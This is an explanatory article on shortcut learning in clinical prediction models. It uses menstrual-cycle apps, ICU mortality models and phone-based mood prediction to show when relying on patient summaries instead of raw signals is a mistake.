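# Shortcut Learning in Clinical Time-Series Models: When Patient Summaries Replace the Raw Signal

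## Clinical time series, patient summaries and shortcuts

Many models that make predictions about a patient's health receive both a raw signal and summary features. The raw signal is a series of measurements in time order, such as nightly temperatures or hourly blood pressure readings. Each summary feature is a single number per patient that stays the same over the prediction period, such as age or an average of past values. A model can score well by relying on the summaries and making little or no use of the signal. Its predictions then go wrong when a patient departs from their usual state, which is often when a prediction would be most useful. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning.

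An app that predicts when a user's next menstrual period will start can draw on two inputs that are easy to tell apart. The summary is the average length of her past cycles. If that average is 28 days, the app adds 28 days to the date her last period began. The signal is her skin temperature, which a ring or watch records every night. Both inputs lead to about the same date in most months, but in some months the dates differ because of the physiology of the cycle.

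### Temperature, ovulation and the next period

A menstrual cycle runs from the first day of one period to the first day of the next. Ovulation, the release of an egg from the ovary, divides it into a follicular phase before and a luteal phase after. After ovulation, the body produces more of the hormone progesterone, which raises body temperature. *Accuracy of an Overnight Axillary-Temperature Sensor for Ovulation Detection* describes a dip in temperature just before ovulation, when oestrogen is high, and then a marked rise. Thigpen, Patel and Zhang (2025) report in *Oura Ring as a Tool for Ovulation Detection* that the sustained rise is about 0.3 to 0.7 °C at the finger. The rise usually begins one to three days after ovulation.

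The follicular phase varies considerably more in length than the luteal phase. Bull, Rowland and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world menstrual cycle characteristics of more than 600,000 menstrual cycles*, analysed 612,613 cycles from users of Natural Cycles, an app for contraception and pregnancy planning. The average cycle lasted 29.3 days, with a follicular phase of 16.9 days (standard deviation 5.3) and a luteal phase of 12.4 days (standard deviation 2.4). Cycles of 36 to 50 days were on average about twelve days longer than cycles of 25 to 30 days, and all but about half a day of that difference came before ovulation.

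The exact figures deserve some caution because the app dated ovulation largely from the temperature rise, and the analysis left out cycles in which the app found no ovulation. Clinical guidelines give 14 days for the luteal phase. *Menstrual Cycle Length and Patterns in a Global Cohort of Women* used hormone tests to date ovulation and found that luteal phases of 14 and 15 days were the most common. Either way, a period follows ovulation by roughly two weeks, so late ovulation delays the period.

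Suppose a user's cycles average 28 days and she normally ovulates around day 15. This month she ovulates on day 22. Her temperature rises between days 23 and 25, and her next period will probably start about 35 days after the last one. A prediction based on her average would still be 28 days, a week too early, because it ignores the ring's data. An app that used the temperature could correct the date about ten days before her period starts. Even before the rise, a temperature that is still flat on day 20 makes a 28-day cycle less likely.

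The temperature signal is noisy, though. AlSaad, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Women's Health Wearables* that skin temperature is only a proxy for progesterone activity, and that infection, medication, stress or a hot room can also change it. A model has to find a shift of a few tenths of a degree in that record, whereas it receives the average cycle length already calculated.

### Kinds of signal and kinds of summary

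A clinical time series is a sequence of timestamped measurements or events from one patient. Some come from hospital and general-practice records, which contain diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results that may be days or years apart. Intensive-care units take measurements much more often. *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) used hourly data on 28 vital signs and laboratory values from the first 24 hours of 11,035 patients' stays to predict who would later die in hospital. Time series also come from wearable devices, such as rings and wristbands that record heart rate, skin temperature, movement and sleep, and sensors that track glucose through the day.

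Summary features accompany these signals and come from quite different sources. The simplest are fixed traits, such as age, sex or whether an admission was an emergency. They require no sensor and cannot change while the model makes its prediction.

Averages of past values are a second kind of patient summary. Some are averages of an input. *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting* (2026) notes that studies with wearables often treat skin temperature as a static or averaged variable and do little to model how it changes. If the period app averaged a month of nightly temperatures, it would lose the shift after ovulation. Other averages summarise past values of the outcome, such as cycle length. These are especially powerful because each can be used directly as a prediction that the patient will be at their usual value.

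Calibration readings play a similar role in devices. A cuffless blood pressure monitor estimates pressure from the pulse wave at the wrist or finger, and many such monitors first need a reading from an ordinary arm cuff. That reading becomes a constant input to every later estimate, even though it is an earlier direct measurement of the same quantity the device has to predict.

The last kind comes from the recording process. Johnson and colleagues computed, for each vital sign and laboratory value, whether staff had measured it at all, when they first and last did so, and how often the record switched from missing to measured. These features depend on what doctors and nurses chose to check, and can carry information about a patient even when the measured values do not.

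The distinction between signal and summary is a little blurred. The same intensive-care study also used the slope of each series and the share of hours it spent above or below a threshold. Each is one number per patient, but a slope keeps some information about the order of events, which an average over the same hours loses.

### How models combine the two

Early clinical models received only summaries, and many still do. Each patient becomes one row of a table, and most information about the order of measurements is lost before training. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this approach in *mtslearn*, a software toolkit for medical time series, using records of COVID-19 patients. They reduced each series to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, minimum and median, added the length of the record, and trained XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict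 death. A period app that uses only the average cycle length takes the same approach with a single feature.

A sequence network takes the signal itself as input. Some, such as the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit, process one time step after another and carry a memory forward, while a Transformer relates all the time steps to one another at once. Jiang and colleagues used a Transformer to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive-care records. *FemWear* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses a sequence model to predict periods, among other outcomes. The network converts each day of wearable data, including temperature, into a list of numbers, and a gated recurrent unit processes the days in order. An output layer then gives the probability that a period will start within 24 hours and within 72 hours. Such a model does not need the average cycle length as a separate input,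 although a network can sometimes recover a constant like this from the signal.

The two can also meet inside one network. One branch compresses the signal x₁, …, x_T into a short vector h, the summaries s enter through a second branch, and the final layers compute the prediction from both:

ŷ = g(h(x₁, …, x_T), s)

*Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment* (Pollington, Denaxas and colleagues, 2025), a review of 62 studies of patient records, describes a version with a convolutional network, which extracts features by sliding a short window along the time axis. Connected layers then combine these features with static variables such as demographics. The formula allows g to give h no weight. If s alone reduces the training error enough, the finished model may be close to a function of s, however large its signal branch is.

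### Errors, rankings and test patients

Researchers normally train a model on one group of patients and test its predictions on another. No patient's data must appear in both groups. If some of a user's cycles are in the training data and others in the test data, the model may already have learned her typical cycle length, which would make its score higher than it would be for a new user. Thigpen and colleagues developed their temperature method on 30,000 cycles and tested it on 1,155 cycles from other users. Wang and Li also split their data by participant.

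Predictions of an outcome such as a date or a blood pressure are usually scored by mean absolute error, the average size of the error in the outcome's own units. Thigpen and colleagues used it to compare two methods of dating ovulation. The calendar method subtracted 13 days from the user's median cycle length over the past six months. The temperature method looked for the ovulation-related rise in her finger temperature. The mean absolute error was 3.44 days for the calendar method and 1.26 days for the temperature method, so for this task the raw signal contains a good deal of information that the cycle-length summary lacks.

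The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. All three authors work for the company that makes the ring, and the temperature method detects a rise that has already happened, whereas the calendar method could have estimated the date when the cycle began. Predicting the next period is also a different task from dating the last ovulation. *Performance of Algorithms Using Wrist Temperature for Retrospective Ovulation Day Estimate* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean absolute error of 1.65 days for predicting the next period with an Apple Watch. That figure comes from a preprint without peer review and covers only cycles with a temperature shift of at least 0.2 °C. The algorithm also made its prediction after it had located ovulation.

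A mean absolute error can also hide the cases for which someone would want the signal. A model that is off by one day for nine users and by eight days for the tenth has a respectable-looking error of 1.7 days.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death in hospital or a menstrual period starting within 24 hours, most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Wang and Li obtained about 0.73 for both of their prediction horizons. At the 24-hour horizon, this means the model ranked a day with a period less than 24 hours away above a day without one about 73% of the time. Wang and Li do not consider this good enough for a product.

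The AUROC compares cases from different patients, so part of a model's score can come from lasting differences between them. In the intensive-care data of Johnson and colleagues, the patients who died were 70.9 years old on average, and the others were 64.1. A model using only age would probably score above 0.5 on these data.

In the 31 studies in Pollington and colleagues' review that reported the comparison, sequence models beat models with static inputs by a median of 0.042 by this measure, equivalent to a rise from 0.750 to 0.792. The individual differences ranged from a loss of 0.023 to a gain of 0.33. Only half of the 48 studies that aimed to predict risk had made such a comparison. Johnson and colleagues found that a logistic regression on summaries, fixed traits and the latest measurements did about as well as deep networks. A small gain shows that the sequence added little accuracy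 in those data, but it does not show that any particular network ignored the sequence. Moreover, the summaries in the intensive-care study came from the same 24 hours of signal.

### Shortcut learning

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The article brought together problems that researchers had been discussing separately, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In a clinical model, a shortcut is a predictive rule that scores well on the available patient data but fails in cases the model ought to handle.

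Their medical example is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token that staff had placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could do fairly well by predicting each hospital's usual rate, with little knowledge of what pneumonia looks like. A period app that relies on a user's average cycle length works in much the same way as a network that relies on a hospital's usual rate.

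An ordinary test set does not expose such a rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places. Test patients from the same population as the training patients are like the new pictures with the same arrangement. Splitting the data by patient guards against a model that has memorised individuals, but a rule that never uses the temperature will still pass if most test users have a cycle close to their average.

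The average cycle length is real evidence about the next period, unlike the metal token in the X-rays, which has nothing to do with the lungs and which a radiologist would want the network to ignore. A sensible forecaster would use the average every month, but give it less weight once the temperature pointed to a different date.

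## When relying on a summary is a mistake

A period app that relies on the average cycle length may be making the best of uninformative temperature data, or it may be ignoring good data. People who suspect the latter often argue like this:

1. The summary predicts the outcome well.
2. Accuracy hardly falls if the model does without the signal.
3. Therefore the model has taken a shortcut.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose the app makes its forecast on day 5 of the cycle, when the temperatures so far reveal little or nothing about when ovulation will come. No forecaster could do much better than by using the average. Ignoring the temperatures on day 5 is therefore not a mistake, because the signal is redundant, meaning it holds no information about the outcome beyond what the summary gives.

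The second premise has another weakness. Researchers usually support it by training a second model without the signal, but that model's score does not show what the first model does with the signal.

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Partial-input classifiers, trained on the hypotheses alone, do better than chance, but their scores can't show whether models given both sentences ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model had answered correctly and edited the context so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even against a strong cue in the rest of the example. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial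 Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some full-input models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

### How much the signal adds

The first thing to establish is whether the signal could have helped at all. Its added value is

V = R(S) − R(S, X)

where S is the summary, X is the signal, and R is the lowest expected loss that any prediction rule could achieve from the inputs in brackets. The loss can be any measure of error, such as the absolute error in days. V is never negative, because a rule that receives both inputs is free to disregard X.

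Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) formalize this idea in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*. They define the importance of a group of inputs as the predictive performance that the best possible rule loses without them. They use scores where higher is better, such as the AUROC, so they subtract in the opposite order. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition.

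In an idealised example, a user's cycle lasts 28 days nine times out of ten and 35 days otherwise, because she ovulates a week late. Without temperatures, predicting 28 days every cycle minimises the expected absolute error. That prediction is wrong by seven days in one cycle out of ten, so R(S) is 0.7 days. On day 26, a clean temperature record would show whether ovulation was late, so R(S, X) would be zero and V would be 0.7 days. On day 5, before she ovulates, V is close to zero for the same user and ring.

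For squared error, V also equals the average squared difference between the best prediction with the signal and the best prediction without it. The signal therefore adds value exactly when it would sometimes change the best prediction.

Nobody knows the best possible rules, so researchers train one model on the summary and another on both inputs, and compare their losses. Each model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by some amount, e, and the comparison gives

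L(S model) − L(S and X model) = V + e(S) − e(S, X)

This difference is only an estimate of V and can be too high or too low. A badly trained summary model makes the signal look more valuable than it is, and a badly trained signal model makes it look less valuable. If a network ignores the signal, it will do about as well as the summary model, so the difference will be about zero however large V is. In the example, the comparison would show no gain even though the temperatures could have saved 0.7 days. A result of zero could therefore come from a redundant signal or from a shortcut.

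Confidence intervals do not remove the problem. Williamson and colleagues derive intervals that are valid provided the trained models approach the best rules fast enough as the data grow. A network that never learns to use more than the summary breaks this condition, and its interval could be narrow and centered near zero even when V is large.

Redundancy is also hard to establish in general. The signal is strictly redundant if it is independent of the outcome once the summary is known. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that, when the summary is continuous, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate within a set limit under every form of such independence cannot detect any real dependence more often than that limit. A test is therefore informative only under assumptions about the form of the relationship, and a null result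 alone cannot prove redundancy. A null result is more persuasive if the same network, with the same number of patients, can find an effect that researchers have planted in the signal.

A signal can also contain information that a particular kind of model cannot extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) deals with this by replacing the best possible rule with the best rule in a limited family of models. For example, a small network trained on a few hundred cycles may be unable to find a shift of a few tenths of a degree. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that a feature computed from the data creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. The average cycle length is such a feature if the network also receives the dates of all past periods. Removing it then removes no information, but it may make the network much less accurate.

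### Whether the model uses the signal

V describes the data, and a particular model may or may not take advantage of what the data offer. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar line between two reasons for explaining a prediction. An applicant whom a model has assessed wants to know why that model gave its answer, whereas a biologist searching for relevant genes wants to know about the genes. Combining the two questions gives four cases:

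| | The model uses the signal | The model ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|
| **The signal adds information (V > 0)** | Informed prediction | Neglected signal |
| **The signal adds nothing (V = 0)** | Surplus use | Harmless reliance on the summary |

The common argument is flawed because a model can rely on the patient summary harmlessly, without neglecting the raw signal. The argument can even be wrong about a prediction that the raw signal did inform, if the signal's contribution is too small to show up in the overall accuracy.

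Surplus use covers two different kinds of model. One fits noise in the temperatures and so does worse on new users. The other works out the average cycle length from the signal instead of using the supplied column, which does no harm.

Whether a model uses or ignores an input is a matter of degree, and the answer may change when researchers retrain the same network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its setting, randomness in training can determine which of several correlated features a model learns first. A finding about whether a model ignores an input therefore applies to one trained model, while V applies to any model that could be trained on those inputs.

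### What the model is for

A model can ignore the raw signal and still be adequate for some tasks. Age and earlier diagnoses may be enough to rank newly admitted patients by their risk of death. But a nurse watching one patient overnight needs a prediction that changes when the patient's condition does. A prediction based only on summaries that stay fixed overnight would be the same at midnight and at six in the morning. If the model also had the time of day or the length of the stay, its prediction could follow the typical course for similar patients, but it could not detect that this patient was deviating from it.

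There is still a good case for leaving the purpose out of the definition. Outsiders can investigate V and the model's response to the signal, whereas a developer can restate the purpose after a failure. Models also move from one use to another. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, trained a model to predict death in hospital from data available 12 hours after admission, then tested it on predictions made repeatedly throughout the stay. Its AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 for a model trained to make repeated predictions. The gap gives an idea of how much performance can drop when a model's use changes, but it is not evidence of a neglected signal, because both models used summaries of the preceding 12 hours.

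The case for including the purpose seems stronger, because V has no value until someone has chosen an outcome, a loss, a group of patients and a time of prediction. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed how 287 papers used the term "spurious correlation". Only 12 relied on causation. More common criteria were whether the correlation would hold in new data (126 papers), whether it was relevant to the task (104), whether it was harmful (80), and whether a human would use it (53), and some papers used several. Bell and Wang add that researchers who want a rule to generalise rarely specify to which data, and that no rule can generalise to all data.

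Relying on a summary is reasonable when a prediction is needed before the signal can be recorded. *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* reports that more than a third of the patients studied had left intensive care, alive or dead, within a day, so a model that needs 24 hours of measurements would be too late for them. A model that ranks patients by risk on arrival, using what staff know by then, is not taking a shortcut.

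To avoid choosing a purpose that happens to suit the model, developers can state the purpose before testing and estimate V on the cases it covers. On this view, a model takes a shortcut when the signal would improve its predictions in those cases but it uses the signal too little to get them right. A summary-only model can be sound for ranking patients once, yet the same model can be taking a shortcut when it feeds a display that updates every hour, because a nurse would reasonably take a steady number to mean that the patient is stable.

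This definition does not depend on causation. A confounder is a third factor that influences both an input and the outcome. A user's physiology influences both her past cycles and her next one, so the average of her past cycles predicts the next one well without causing it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but the brightness of the night still predicts the tide fairly well. Conversely, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that removing confounders does not necessarily remove every shortcut, although some authors use "confounder" and "shortcut" as synonyms.

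*SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for medical images, defines shortcuts as signals that are non-causal, irrelevant to the task and unstable when the data change. This definition fits a scanner's identity or a chest drain visible in an X-ray. A user's average cycle length is also non-causal, but it is relevant and fairly stable, so the definition would miss the shortcut in an app that relies on this average and ignores a late ovulation.

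### Hard cases

A blood pressure watch ought to use its calibration reading from a cuff, which gives the wearer's usual level. Suppose the cuff reads 128 mmHg in the morning and the watch then shows between 126 and 130 all day, although a new drug has brought the true pressure down to 105. If the pulse wave contained evidence of the fall, the watch has taken a shortcut, because people wear it to follow such changes. If it contained none, the signal is redundant and no model could have done better with those inputs. The model is then not at fault, but the watch is still unfit for tracking blood pressure. Researchers compare cuffless monitors with and without the pulse wave to try to tell these two cases apart.

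**The average cycle length of a very regular user.** If 49 of her 50 cycles last 28 days and one lasts 35, even perfect temperature data would reduce the prediction error by only 0.14 days per cycle on average. An app that ignores the temperature ring is fine for planning a holiday. But if she wants to know why her period is late, she cares about the unusual cycle, where the temperatures would reduce the error by seven days. Even if all 50 cycles had lasted 28 days, that wouldn't show the temperatures were redundant for her, because the record would contain no late cycle on which to test them.

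Older patients in intensive care die more often, so a model that ranks patients by risk of death at admission should use age. But a patient's age doesn't change when their condition worsens over a few hours, so a model meant to raise an alarm is taking a shortcut if it relies on age and neglects informative vital signs.

It is harder to tell whether a particular model's use of age causes harm. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly image classifiers encoded age and measured whether the performance gaps between ages changed as a result. In a chest X-ray model, the gaps changed slightly with the original training data and strongly after the researchers exaggerated the link between age and disease. In the data for a skin model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others.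 The model encoded age and was less sensitive to acne in older patients, but altering the encoding had no systematic effect on the gaps. A model can therefore encode age and perform worse for older patients without the encoding being the cause.

*Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* describes a simpler check of whether a network has learned more than the patient's age. Training a network to estimate age from electrocardiograms before training it to detect heart attacks improved its detection. The improvement remained when the final model received age and sex directly, which suggests that the network had not only learned to infer age. With those inputs, the AUROC of one network rose from 0.814 to 0.850.

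An intensive-care model that does without vital signs may predict well on patients from the database it was trained on but less well on others. In *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted death from diagnosis codes, the intervals between stays, age and sex. They trained their models on MIMIC-IV, a database from a hospital in Boston. The best AUROC was 0.95 on other patients in that database, 0.858 on an older database from the same hospital and 0.802 on eICU, which covers 208 hospitals.

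These models received no vital signs, so they are not examples of models failing to use them. Yan and colleagues report no model that used vital signs for the same patients, so their results give no estimate of V. The models also used diagnosis codes from the current admission, which introduces a different problem.

Relying on a summary is a mistake when it contains information from after the time of prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, explain that hospitals finalise diagnostic codes only after discharge. A logistic regression on the codes alone predicted death in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.976, helped by codes such as cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome of the same admission, 37 used such diagnostic codes. This is leakage, because the codes would not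 be available when the model is used in practice. It may account for part of the 0.95 that Yan and colleagues obtained, though nobody can tell how much from the published scores.

An average leaks in the same way if it is calculated from a record that includes the outcome. Suppose a user's cycles last 28, 28 and 35 days, and the app has to predict the third. The average of the first two is 28, while the average of all three is 30.3, which is closer to 35 because it includes the 35. This leak lowers the summary model's error and so reduces the apparent gain from the signal, which can be enough to make a valuable signal look redundant. Calculating the average from only the first two cycles fixes the leak, and the app should keep that version.

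The choice of time window can also leak information about the outcome. Sherman and colleagues predicted low potassium from data ending 12 hours before each blood test, and their model's AUROC was 0.897 on test data selected in the same way. The model scored only 0.740 when it made predictions at regular intervals from admission, as it would in practice. A model trained on regular intervals scored 0.829.

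The number of tests a doctor has ordered can help a model rank patients while ordering habits stay the same, because a doctor who orders a potassium test may already suspect that the value has changed. The count causes no leakage if it stops at the time of prediction. But a model meant to warn the doctor before she suspects anything needs the measurements themselves, and a high score does not guarantee that it uses them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined this problem in a network that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, and found it ambiguous whether the network relied on physiology or on how the hospital delivered care.

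### Merging codes and averaging over time

Some evidence that appears to favour summaries concerns a different operation. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018) used data from 21,877 intensive-care stays at the Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The hospital changed its record system in 2008, which gave the same measurements new codes. White blood cell count, for example, had three codes in the old system and another in the new one. A model trained on the raw codes from the first two years could not match the new codes to the old ones, and its AUROC for predicting death fell by about 0.3 on data from ten years later.

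Nestor and colleagues then merged the codes that stood for the same measurement. Models trained on the merged data held up much better, and those retrained each year on all the earlier data kept their performance through the change of system. The merged data still consisted of hourly values for the first 24 hours, in their original order, so this "aggregation", as they call it, differs from averaging a patient's values over time, though the name could suggest otherwise. A rising white cell count still appeared as a rise in the merged data, whereas a 24-hour average would have removed it.

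## Why regular patients make the personal average hard to beat

A personal baseline predicts that a patient will be at their own usual value. A period app uses one if it always predicts a user's next period by adding her average cycle length to the date of her last period. Models that also use sensor data often do only slightly better. One reason is that when a patient's values stay close to their average, predicting the average leaves little error for the sensor data to remove.

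### Variation between and within patients

The outcome for patient i on occasion t splits into three parts:

y_it = μ + b_i + w_it

Here μ is the population mean, b_i is the distance between the patient's own long-run average and μ, and w_it is the patient's departure from that average on this occasion. The b_i make up the between-person variation and the w_it the within-person variation. Each patient's departures average out to zero, so the two variances add up to the total, σ_b² + σ_w². The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-person share of that total:

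ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Someone who knows a patient's true average predicts μ + b_i and is wrong by w_it. The mean squared error is then σ_w², which means that the personal average explains a share of the variance equal to the ICC. Now suppose that a signal explains a share q of the within-person variance. The error falls to (1 − q)σ_w², and the explained share rises to

ICC + (1 − ICC)q

Suppose the average cycle lengths of an app's users have a standard deviation of 3 days, and each user's cycles vary around her own average with a standard deviation of 1.5 days. The variances are 9 and 2.25, so the ICC is 0.80. If nightly temperatures explain 30% of the within-person variance, adding them to the personal average raises the explained share of total variance from 0.80 to 0.86, and the explained share of within-person variance from 0 to 0.30.

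Both pairs of numbers describe the same improvement. A reader who sees only the pooled figures could easily conclude that the temperatures hardly matter, although they account for almost a third of what the average leaves unexplained. The user already knows that her cycles are usually longer or shorter than other people's, so she needs the app to predict how each cycle will differ from her own average.

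The ICC depends on the outcome and the group of people studied. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) followed students over an academic year and found ICCs from 0.53 to 0.91. The highest was for RMSSD, a measure of how much the interval between heartbeats varies. At an ICC of 0.91, a signal with a q of 0.3 adds less than 3 percentage points to the explained variance, and a perfect signal adds 9. At an ICC of 0.53, a signal with a q of 0.3 adds 14 points.

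In practice, a patient's true average has to be estimated from past values. If those values are independent, the average of n of them has an expected squared error of σ_w²(1 + 1/n), so an average of six past cycles has a squared error about 17% higher than the true average would. A model can therefore beat a short-run average just by estimating the patient's usual level more accurately, without predicting any departures from it. If the average includes the value it is supposed to predict, its expected squared error is only σ_w²(1 − 1/n), which is zero for a patient with a single value.

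### User lift in mood prediction

*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) examined attempts to infer people's mood from their phones and reported that guessing each person's own average could explain over 80% of the variance in some mood measures. A model with that score looks impressive next to a population baseline, which makes the same prediction for everyone, but it may have learned nothing about why a person feels worse on one day than on another.

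User lift is the personal baseline's error minus the model's error, computed separately for each person. A positive value means the model did better than the person's own average. Researchers can examine how user lift varies across people and test whether its mean is above zero.

DeMasi and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. StudentLife, which followed students at an American university for a term, had 15 participants with enough data. Friends and Family, which covered people at another university and their families, had 31. Both contained phone locations and daily stress ratings, and Friends and Family also had happiness ratings. They turned each day's locations into features such as time spent at home, the number of places visited and how routine the day was. They then predicted each participant's day with a model fitted only to that person's other days. In one task, they predicted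 whether the person was stressed (or happy) that day, and the personal baseline was the person's most frequent state. In the other, they predicted the rating itself, and the baseline was the person's mean.

| Outcome | Error measure | Personal baseline | Model | Average user lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, StudentLife | Wrong days | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | 0.481 |
| Happiness, Friends and Family | Wrong days | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
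| Stress, Friends and Family | Wrong days | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | 0.240 |
| Stress, StudentLife | Root mean squared error | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
| Happiness, Friends and Family | Root mean squared error | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
| Stress, Friends and Family | Root mean squared error | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

No user lift was significantly above zero, although the same models easily beat the population baseline.

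The negative values in the last three rows probably make the models look worse than they are. DeMasi and colleagues computed the personal averages over the entire dataset, including the day to be predicted, whereas the models were trained without it. For a participant with 30 days of data, the minimum, leaving that day out raises the average's error by a factor of 30/29. The errors of 0.75, 0.81 and 1.10 then become 0.78, 0.84 and 1.14, very close to the models' errors. A model that had learned only the mean of the other days would therefore have produced about the same results. It would also have done slightly worse than the baseline for every participant, which would explain the p-values near 1. The gap would be smaller for participants with more days.

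DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed studies published since 2010 that predicted people's subjective states from sensors. Only about 23% reported a personal baseline. DeMasi and colleagues write that the other 77% compared their models with a population baseline, but elsewhere in the paper they say roughly half of the studies reported a population baseline, so many apparently reported no baseline at all.

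The experiments used small groups of people who were not patients. DeMasi and colleagues acknowledge that people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would leave more variation for a signal to explain. The stress classifier for Friends and Family had an error rate across days 1.8 percentage points lower than the baseline's, and with at most 31 people, the test could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

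An error equal to the baseline's also does not show that the models did not use location. A model's predictions could depend strongly on location, being better than the baseline's on some days and worse on others, and still have the same overall error.

In an earlier study, models predicted mood less accurately than the personal average did. Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, tried to replicate a report that models based on phone use could predict up to 93% of mood ratings to within a set margin. They followed 27 Dutch students for six weeks and built a regression for each one. On a ten-point mood scale, the regressions were right for 55% to 57% of days, compared with 62% for the student's mean.

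Each regression was fitted to at most 42 days of data, with inputs selected from 53 variables. Asselbergs and colleagues blame overfitting: the regressions fitted chance patterns that did not recur on new days. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether phone use contains information about mood.

### Newer comparisons

*Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* (Allgaier and Pryss, 2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with seven datasets from four health apps. Users regularly answered questionnaires about tinnitus, COVID-19 symptoms, mental health, physical health or stress. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, used the current questionnaire to predict one answer on the next. The simple rules repeated either the user's last answer or their typical answer so far.

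Allgaier and Pryss ranked eight methods on each dataset by a classification score that penalised unstable results. Repeating the last answer had an average rank of 3.29 (lower is better), and predicting the typical answer had 3.57. The forest also had 3.57 when the validation procedure kept each user's answers together. When the researchers chose the test users at random instead of taking the newest ones, the forest ranked best of the three, with 3.06 against 3.46 and 4.43. The simple rules were therefore competitive with the forest but did not always beat it. The researchers deliberately left the forests untuned, and the inputs were questionnaire answers, so the results don't show how these methods compare on raw sensor signals.

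Several studies from 2026 again predicted mood. *Exploring Daily Emotional Well-Being through Personalized Data Analysis* (Rodríguez Rodríguez, 2026) again used StudentLife, this time to predict daily happiness on a four-point scale. Using the population mean as the prediction gave a mean absolute error of 0.71, and using each student's own mean gave 0.53. A regression on sleep, stress, phone use and social contact, which had complete data for only 65 days, did no better than the population mean. The advantage of the personal mean is probably overstated, because each student's mean included the day being predicted and 17 of the 38 students had only one or two ratings.

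*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, and it addresses the worry about healthy volunteers because its participants were 242 outpatients with depression, anxiety or related disorders. They rated their sadness, fear, hostility and guilt up to eight times a day for two weeks, which gave 19,792 ratings with matching phone and smartwatch data. The best model was only marginally better than predicting each patient's mean. Hammelrath and colleagues condensed heart rate, steps and location into features for the two hours before each rating, and they suggest that less processed data might improve the predictions.

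Regularity cannot fully explain such results. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, collected ratings from 133 adults five times a day for two weeks and tested their models on each person's last four ratings. The person's earlier mean explained 40.2% of the variance in negative feelings and 36.1% in positive ones, far less than 80%, which left plenty for a signal to explain. A transformer given both phone data and each person's past ratings raised the explained share to 45.2% for negative feelings. For positive feelings, the share fell to 32.5%, although the mean absolute error hardly changed.

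The 5-point gain for negative feelings corresponds to a q of about 0.08, because the mean had left 59.8% of the variance unexplained. Some of that remainder was noise in the ratings. Zhu and colleagues put the ratings' within-person reliability at 0.64, so even a perfect measure of how people felt could have explained only about 64% of the within-person variance. The transformer explained far less. Here the average was hard to beat mainly because the model got little information from the phone data. Either the data contained little, or the network failed to extract it.

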